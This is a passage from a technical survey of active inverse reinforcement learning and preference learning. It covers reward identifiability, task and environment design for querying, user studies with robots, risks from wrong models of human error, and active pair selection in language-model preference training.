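A learner cannot learn some facts about the reward even if it asks about every state as often as it likes. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide this ambiguity into two kinds. They set aside representational ambiguity, which is harmless because shifting or rescaling all the rewards together changes no decision in any environment. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions fit the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

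Suppose the robot is on its six-cell grid, with the charger in the top right corner and a discount factor of 0.9. A second reward function adds 0.9 to every action that ends in the top middle cell and subtracts 1 from every action taken there. A robot that enters the cell gains 0.9 now and loses 1 a step later, which discounts to 0.9, so the two changes cancel. Inside the cell, the Q-values of all four actions fall by the same amount. Both reward functions therefore give the same differences between Q-values within each state. Even a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would choose each action with the same probability under both, so no number of state queries can tell them apart. This kind of change to the reward is called potential shaping.

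If a wall is added between the top left and top middle cells, a robot that tries to move east from the top left corner bumps into it, but the second reward function still gives 0.9 for the move. A robot planning with that function will bump into the wall forever, because this is worth 9 in total and the four-step walk around to the charger is worth only 6.56. The original reward function gives nothing for bumping into the wall.

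Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring how much loss such ambiguity could cause. They consider every reward function that fits the data and choose the plan whose largest possible loss is smallest. If the robot behind the wall must either walk or keep bumping, walking loses at most 9 − 6.56 = 2.44, while bumping could lose 6.56, so it should walk. Without the wall, the ambiguity causes no loss, because the same actions are best under both reward functions. Whether the learner needs more data therefore depends on where it will use the reward. If even the safest plan could lose too much, the learner needs a different kind of evidence, such as a demonstration in the grid with the wall.

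### Choosing the dynamics

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models a person who has the same hidden reward function in every task, while each task adds its own known reward. The paper proves that if the learner can design the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs to find every value of the hidden reward function to within ε grows only with log(1/ε).

The proof uses a simple environment in which each state has one action that stays put and another that leads permanently to a reference state worth zero. If the person stays, the hidden reward plus the task's reward is at least zero, and if the person leaves, the sum is at most zero. Suppose a state's hidden reward is 0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With a task reward of 0, the person stays, so the hidden reward is at least 0. With a task reward of −0.5, the person leaves,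 so the hidden reward is at most 0.5. Each task halves the interval, so seven tasks locate the reward to within 0.01.

Seven demonstrations are enough for any number of states, but only because each one reveals the best action in every state at once. With single-state queries, a problem with 100 states would take 693. The result also assumes that the demonstrator never errs and that the learner can design tasks without restriction. Amin and Singh had earlier proved a similar logarithmic result for a learner that changes only the dynamics. They also showed that when the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments, greedily picking the most informative one is within logarithmic factors of the best strategy.

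If someone else picks the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward, because it might get the same task every day. But it could then copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes, so Amin and colleagues judge the learner by how many mistakes it makes. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of reward functions that are still possible and acts as if the one at the centre were correct. After a significant mistake, one that loses more than ε in reward, the person shows the right behaviour. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With ten unknown reward parameters, each significant mistake shrinks the volume by at least 4.4%. For d parameters, the total number of significant mistakes grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε).

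Later work applies the idea to demonstrators who sometimes err. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) adapts the environment's dynamics to expose weaknesses in the current reward estimate. In experiments, this produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random environments, but the paper gives no guarantee. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a learner that chooses from a fixed set of environments. The learner takes the environments in turn during a warm-up, then picks the one where the demonstrator's behaviour depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

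Their theorem bounds the value lost in the worst of the available environments. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is inversely proportional to the total number of demonstrated trajectories. After the warm-up, this rate does not depend on the number of available environments, whereas the guarantee for taking them in turn gets worse as redundant ones are added. In an environment outside the set, there may be a further error that neither more data nor better queries can reduce, because some parts of the reward that affect behaviour there cannot be learned from any of the available environments. A more varied set of environments can reduce this error.

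Villin and colleagues tested the method on random decision problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available environments. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss over 1,000 new environments. The table shows this loss, averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100.

| How the learner chose environments | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
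| Warm-up, then most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| The 2024 environment design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments differed evenly, using several of them mattered far more than choosing among them. Choosing helped most when some environments were nearly redundant and others were unusual. In another set, where all ten environments revealed the same information, choosing made no difference.

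The version without a warm-up did best, although the theorem does not cover it. The length of the warm-up that the theorem requires depends on the unknown reward, so the learner cannot calculate it, and Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget. The same pattern appeared in a test with 100 random mazes of 49 cells, each with three goals of unknown value. Without a warm-up, the learner needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that a learner taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories.

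The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block all three goals but leave the rest of the maze open, the simulated demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same.

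## Human demonstrators and the learning of human values

In nearly all the work described so far, the demonstrator was a program, but the usual reason for studying active querying is to learn what people want. Bajgar and colleagues start from three principles for beneficial AI in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). An AI system's only objective should be to realize human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning fits these principles closely. The prior over reward functions expresses the uncertainty, the demonstrations are the behaviour, and the learner plans with the posterior.

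The principles don't require the learner to choose its own questions, but Bajgar and colleagues give two further reasons to let it. Demonstrations take up scarce human time, and ordinary demonstrations may rarely include the risky situations where an AI system most needs to behave reliably. A careful driver might go for years without showing what to do when a lorry sheds its load, but a learner that can ask doesn't have to wait for that to happen. Brown and colleagues found some support for this idea in a driving simulator they built. As they supplied more demonstrations of safe driving, ActiveVaR's queries moved towards less frequent states and corner cases that the demonstrations had not covered.

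### Tests with people

No published study seems to have tested the 2009 rule's queries on human demonstrators. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) lists the 2009 paper among work on active learning with humans, but the 2009 paper's experiments used simulated demonstrators.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) comes closest to testing active queries with human demonstrators. Its learner can choose which states to ask about, much as ActiveVaR does. In simulation, it needed to ask about roughly 13% fewer states than it did with random choice. But in the experiment with 11 people, the participants chose the demonstrations themselves, and the experiment tested only how the learner decides that it has seen enough. Participants taught a grid task and a driving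 task, using a reward function that they either received or designed.

The learner needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from the human demonstrators than from the simulated one, which picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the people picked more informative states. If so, random choice is too weak a baseline, because a query rule has to improve on what a person would choose to show anyway.

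Cakmak and colleagues found that people can also be poor at choosing examples. They had 24 people teach Simon, a humanoid robot, concepts about pairs of paper shapes, such as a "house", which was a pink triangle on top of a square. In one session the robot only listened, and in three others it could also ask for particular examples, which it chose using query by committee, the idea behind the 2009 rule. Without queries, only six of the 24 taught the concept exactly, and people tended to overestimate how much the robot had learned. The robot learned more accurately with queries. However, everyone did the session without queries first, and each session used a different concept, so practice or an easier concept may explain part of the gain.

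These findings may be compatible. The robot's table allowed 552 different pairs, and even someone who is good at choosing informative examples will find it hard to remember which kinds they have already covered.

The queries did not save a significant amount of time, because people kept teaching after the robot had learned the concept. When the robot asked a question after every example, people felt less in control, and some disliked being asked so often. Two thirds preferred a robot that asked only when invited to one that decided when to ask. Participants sometimes ignored the robot's questions.

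### Which questions suit people

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, began by studying what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve participants watched videos of unfamiliar tasks and asked about 41 questions each. Of these questions, 82% were about features of the task, such as whether the grip mattered, and only 4% were requests for a demonstration. Then 18 other people taught the robot Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda, and answered three types of scripted questions.

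| Simon's question | Time to ask | Time to answer | Voted smartest | Voted least smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this motion right? | 14 s | 3 s | 3 | 6 |
| Can you show me from here? | 7 s | 24 s | 2 | 11 |
| Does this feature matter? | 10 s | 7 s | 13 | 1 |

Most participants thought the request for a demonstration, called a trajectory query, was the least smart question. It took seven times as long to answer as the yes-or-no question about a motion. With the time Simon needed to ask included, it took less than twice as long (31 seconds against 17), and a demonstration contains far more information than a yes or no. Simon always paired each type of question with the same skill, so the skills may also have affected the votes.

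State queries would have been even harder. Cakmak and Thomaz consider them useful when a robot has a few distinct actions that a person can name, but impractical for continuous movement. Few people could say which motor commands a robot arm should receive in a given position.

In other kinds of query, people judge behaviour instead of producing it. In Cui and Niekum's critiques (2018), the learner shows a trajectory and the person marks its good and bad parts. In the method of Sadigh and colleagues (2017), the learner generates two trajectories and the person picks the better one. Bajgar and colleagues think such a comparison generally provides less information than a demonstration but is a useful alternative when people find the task hard to demonstrate well. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) brings comparisons closer to state queries, and includes a user study in which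 people said which action they preferred in a driving task.

### Targeted questions and explanations

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use comparisons to correct for flaws in demonstrations. People teaching a robot cannot attend to everything. Someone showing it how to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to a bystander. A learner that assumes the demonstrations fully reflect what the person cares about may conclude that keeping the cup away from the bystander hardly matters.

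In their method, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop, and the learner has to infer the weights. It sorts the features into three groups and edits its distribution over the weights before asking anything:

- **Well taught (the laptop):** It keeps what the demonstrations showed.
- **Poorly taught (the bystander):** It discards what they seemed to show and treats all weights as equally plausible.
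- **Irrelevant (an apple on the table):** It assumes that the weight is close to zero.

The learner then chooses the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reveal the most about the weights. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the bystander, so the pairs tend to differ in how close the cup comes to the bystander. The robot can also tell the person teaching it that it is unsure about this feature and ask them to focus on it.

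Merker and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with a robot arm carrying either a utensil past a stove or coffee past a laptop. The simulated teacher's ten demonstrations neglected one or two features. Compared with standard active preference learning, editing the distribution improved the reward of the learner's preferred trajectories by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four queries in one configuration of the stove scene.

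These percentages are for simulated people only. The user study had 12 participants, who did the coffee task with and without the edited distribution, and with and without explanations. Merker and colleagues told them the objectives, which were to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. In each of the four conditions, participants saw three good trajectories and answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. The laptop was the poorly taught feature in one task and the person in the other.

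Both the edited distribution and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward after ten comparisons (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, clarified their purpose, and reduced workload. But participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings showed no significant preference among the four conditions. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without being told which one to focus on.

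The study makes a good case for telling people what a question is about. Its evidence for choosing questions carefully is weaker, because all four conditions selected queries by expected information gain and none selected them at random. Editing the distribution also changes what the learner believes before it asks anything, so better questions may account for only part of the improvement. In the simulations, a learner that aimed its questions at the neglected features but kept the misleading distribution did worse than one with the edited distribution.

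Merker and colleagues also gave the learner the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to infer from the demonstrations. Because they assigned the participants' objectives, the study measured how well people can convey a given goal, not whether the questions would uncover the participants' own goals.

Comparisons were much less physically demanding than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for the comparisons, at 17.4 versus 24.2, but that difference was not statistically significant.

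### How human answers can mislead

A person may not know what they would do in a situation that a program constructed. One of Simon's requests started with its hand high above the salad bowl, where people were unlikely to begin. A learner could avoid strange questions by asking only about states that the demonstrator reaches unprompted, as in the Lunar Lander test, but it would then miss some of the rare, risky situations that motivate active querying.

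It is better to give people more context. In 2009, Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso studied how adding information about a robot's state to its questions could make people's answers more accurate, and the explanations in the coffee study also suggest that context helps. A simulator can also show dangerous situations safely. Merker and colleagues used one for their comparisons because a real robot would need a safety filter, which would leave only acceptable behaviour to compare.

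Tasks such as driving can also be easier to demonstrate in whole runs than in isolated snapshots, but a run includes many moments that the learner would not have asked about. In Bajgar and colleagues' earlier experiments on small grids, with simulated demonstrators, the learner learned more from one trajectory than from one state query. But trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner learned more from the same number of separately chosen states than from one trajectory. The better option therefore depends on how much longer a person takes to answer about nine separate questions than to complete one run, which those experiments could not measure.

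A wrong model of human error is more serious, because it can make the learner confident in a false reward. Suppose the robot asks someone to consider only the bystander when comparing two routes. Route A passes one step farther from the bystander, and route B passes two steps farther from the laptop. The person cares equally about both and can't help considering the laptop, so with η = 1 they choose B 73% of the time. The learner assumes they ignored the laptop, so it expects them to choose A 73% of the time if they care about the bystander and 50% of the time if they don't.

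If the learner starts with even odds and seven of ten answers favour B, its odds that the person does not care about the bystander rise to about 25 to 1. After 20 answers in the same proportion, they are about 600 to 1. More queries of this kind only strengthen the mistake, and an active learner will soon stop asking about the bystander because it has little uncertainty left to resolve.

The best reply is to make the learner uncertain about its model of the person too. A learner that considered that people might still notice the laptop could vary the two distances separately to find out. This has limits, because some errors and some rewards produce the same behaviour. For example, a demonstrator who cares twice as much can act the same as one who is twice as careful. Scattered mistakes are less of a worry. In the study by Trinh and colleagues, 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid and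 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, including some under reward functions that the participants had designed themselves. In simulation, the learner was more than 95% accurate in judging whether it had seen enough until about 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal. But it stopped too early in more than 5% of cases once around 20% were suboptimal.

People who know that a learner is watching may also teach instead of acting normally. This can help, and may be why Trinh and colleagues needed so few demonstrations. A demonstrator who chooses an informative state does no harm if they then act normally, because the likelihood formula concerns only the action taken in that state. But someone who exaggerates, for example by taking a very wide detour around a puddle to make a point, will lead the learner to overestimate how bad puddles are. Letting the learner choose the states does not prevent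 this, so the learner would also need a model of how people teach.

### Preference-based training of language models

Developers often train language models on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. The usual formula for these predictions, the Bradley-Terry model, is the Boltzmann formula with two options. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The learner can still choose informative queries, and unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, it does not have to solve a decision problem for every candidate reward.

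It is less clear that uncertainty is the right thing to look for. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated responses with 30 language models and tested ways of choosing two responses per prompt for a judge to compare. They then used the judge's comparisons to fine-tune a model and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows each model's benchmark improvement over the base model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise.

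| How the pairs were chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Large model against small model, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparison is the method most like the 2009 rule. It was worse than random choice for fine-tuning, and its lead for the reward model was small enough to be noise. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap worked much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones.

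The best fine-tuning score came from a method that uses no answers from the judge and assumes that a large model's response is better than a small model's. This suggests that much of the benefit for fine-tuning comes from a clear contrast between good and bad responses, not from learning what the judge prefers. The same method produced by far the worst reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) does nearly the opposite and chooses pairs that are almost tied, on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous and therefore informative to query. The two approaches may suit different goals, since a near-tie can help locate the boundary between preferred and rejected responses while giving a model little to imitate.

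*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active choice. The active method selected the prompts where the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, it won no more comparisons than random choice, although each round took about 20 times as long. Active choice did help when training was fragile. With one small model, random choice sometimes caused a collapse in general ability, which active choice avoided.

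Oh and colleagues suggest that the responses were already informative enough for random choice to work well. Their pairs also came from the model in training, whereas Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models of very different sizes. This difference may explain why looking for large gaps helped in only one of the two studies. Both studies used models as judges, so they show how efficiently a model can learn from another model's ratings, not how well it learns human values.

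Active querying is more useful when each answer has to come from a particular person. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) point out that language models can use large existing datasets, while assistive robots must try out each setting on the individual user. They assume two minutes per query, so 200 queries would take the user over six and a half hours. Their query rule learned preferences from fewer queries than rules that consider only information gain about the reward, but so far this has been shown only with simulated users.
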